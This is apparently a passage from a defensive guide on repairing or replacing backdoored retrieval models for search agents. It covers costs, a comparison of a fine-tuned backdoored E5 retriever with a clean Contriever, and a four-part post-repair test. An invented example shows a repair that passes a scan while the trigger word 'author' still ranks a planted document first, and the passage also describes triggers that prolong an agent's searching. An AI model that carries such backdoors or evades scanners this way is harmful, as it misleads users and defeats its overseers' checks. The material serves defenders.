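Published prices for this work are hard to find, but the computation is easy to estimate. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, and training takes about three times as many operations as encoding. The estimates in the table are based on 130 tokens per text, a graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second and a rental price of $3 an hour. The training estimates are for five passes over 27,500 pairs, with 16 passages per query, as in the shortest repair by Xu and colleagues.

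| Size of encoder | Training | Encoding 21 million passages | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million weights, about the size of E5-base without its word embeddings | 25 minutes | 1.3 hours | $5 |
| 8 billion weights | 40 hours | 121 hours | $480 |

Actual bills will be higher, because hardware rarely runs at a steady speed and these figures exclude storage and failed attempts. Even so, the computing costs far less than the staff time needed to collect clean pairs and test the result.

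The options differ more in how many attempts they need than in how much work each attempt takes. Switching to another published retriever requires one new index and no training. Retraining from a trusted base requires one training run and one index if it goes well. A repair may need several candidates, each with its own index (or at least an index of a sample of the corpus) and a new round of backdoor tests.

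Repair therefore makes sense mainly when the suspect checkpoint has learned something that can't be learned from the defender's own training pairs, perhaps from a large private dataset in a specialised field. It is also more promising when a scan has recovered the real trigger, because training can then target it directly. The joint guidance lists pruning and fine-tuning among effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes to a model, though they often reduce its performance. Neither worked on Xu and colleagues' retriever, so pruning or fine-tuning a checkpoint is no reason to approve it.

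Their experiments also give some idea of what a replacement would lose. They took Contriever-MSMARCO, a public retriever, and adapted it to agentic search with one pass over clean training data. The clean version can be compared with their backdoored E5 retriever after its best fine-tuning repair:

| | HotpotQA, clean F1 | HotpotQA, triggered F1 | TriviaQA, clean F1 | TriviaQA, triggered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
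| Backdoored E5, fine-tuned on clean pairs | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Contriever, adapted by one pass of clean training | 51.0 | Not tested | 70.3 | Not tested |

The replacement scores 4.5 points lower on HotpotQA and only slightly lower on TriviaQA. If inserting "author" had no effect on the clean Contriever, the backdoored model would have the better average on HotpotQA unless the trigger appeared in more than 15% of questions. That average matters less if the trigger is common in the questions the defender cares about most.

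### Testing the repaired model

A repair can satisfy a scanner and leave the backdoor working. Consider a scan that inserts a candidate trigger into many queries and raises a flag if their mean similarity to one another is above 0.9. In this invented example, the trigger promotes one planted document:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Planted document's score, every triggered query | 0.99 | 0.85 |
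| Best genuine document's score, every triggered query | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mean similarity of triggered queries | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Scan verdict | Flagged | Passed |
| First result for every triggered query | Planted document | Planted document |

The repair has spread the triggered queries evenly around the planted document, so their mean similarity to one another is 0.85², or 0.72. They are still closer to that document than to any genuine one. Xu and colleagues' weak purification had much the same effect on a real retriever. Their untargeted model still answered "Ty Cobb" to a question about the "Georgia Peach" after purification, but with "author" added to the question, the search agent used all five searches and found no answer.

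The check after a repair should therefore look at search results as well as scan scores, and it needs four parts.

The defender should measure clean retrieval quality on queries that were not used in the repair, and compare the repaired model with both the original suspect and the trusted base. If the repaired model's quality has fallen to the base model's level, there is no longer a reason to keep the suspect checkpoint.

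The defender should insert the recovered trigger at different positions in several hundred queries and count how often it changes the top results more than it does in the base model. If this never happens in 300 randomly chosen queries, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The defender should also test altered versions of the trigger, because Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often still activate backdoors in language models, and a repair trained on one exact phrase might miss them.

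A repaired checkpoint needs a fresh scan with a different method, because a repair that trained the model to ignore what the first scanner found will improve that scanner's score. If the first scan was a trigger search, for example, the defender could next compare the repaired model's responses with those of the trusted base model.

To check that the repaired model is stable over many queries, the defender should run real queries through it and the base model, then group the results by the words in the queries. A word that appears in 0.8% of queries will appear in about 20 of 2,500. Warning signs include one document that keeps appearing for unrelated questions and much worse results for queries that contain a particular word. The defender should compare rankings rather than raw scores, since adding the same amount to every score would leave the results unchanged.

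If a language model does the searching, the defender should also record how many searches each question takes. The mildest version of Xu and colleagues' search-prolonging backdoor increased the number of searches by 16% to 25% and lowered F1 by 9 to 13 points. The full-strength version made answers take 80% to 126% longer.

If the recovered trigger still works after repair, the defender should replace the checkpoint, because there is little reason to expect another repair to do better. The defender should also test any suspicious word from the stability test in the same direct way, on new queries. If all four parts go well, the defender can encode the full corpus and record the exact checkpoint version in the registry. If the checkpoint is later fine-tuned or merged, it becomes a different model and has to go through the scans and the stability test again.
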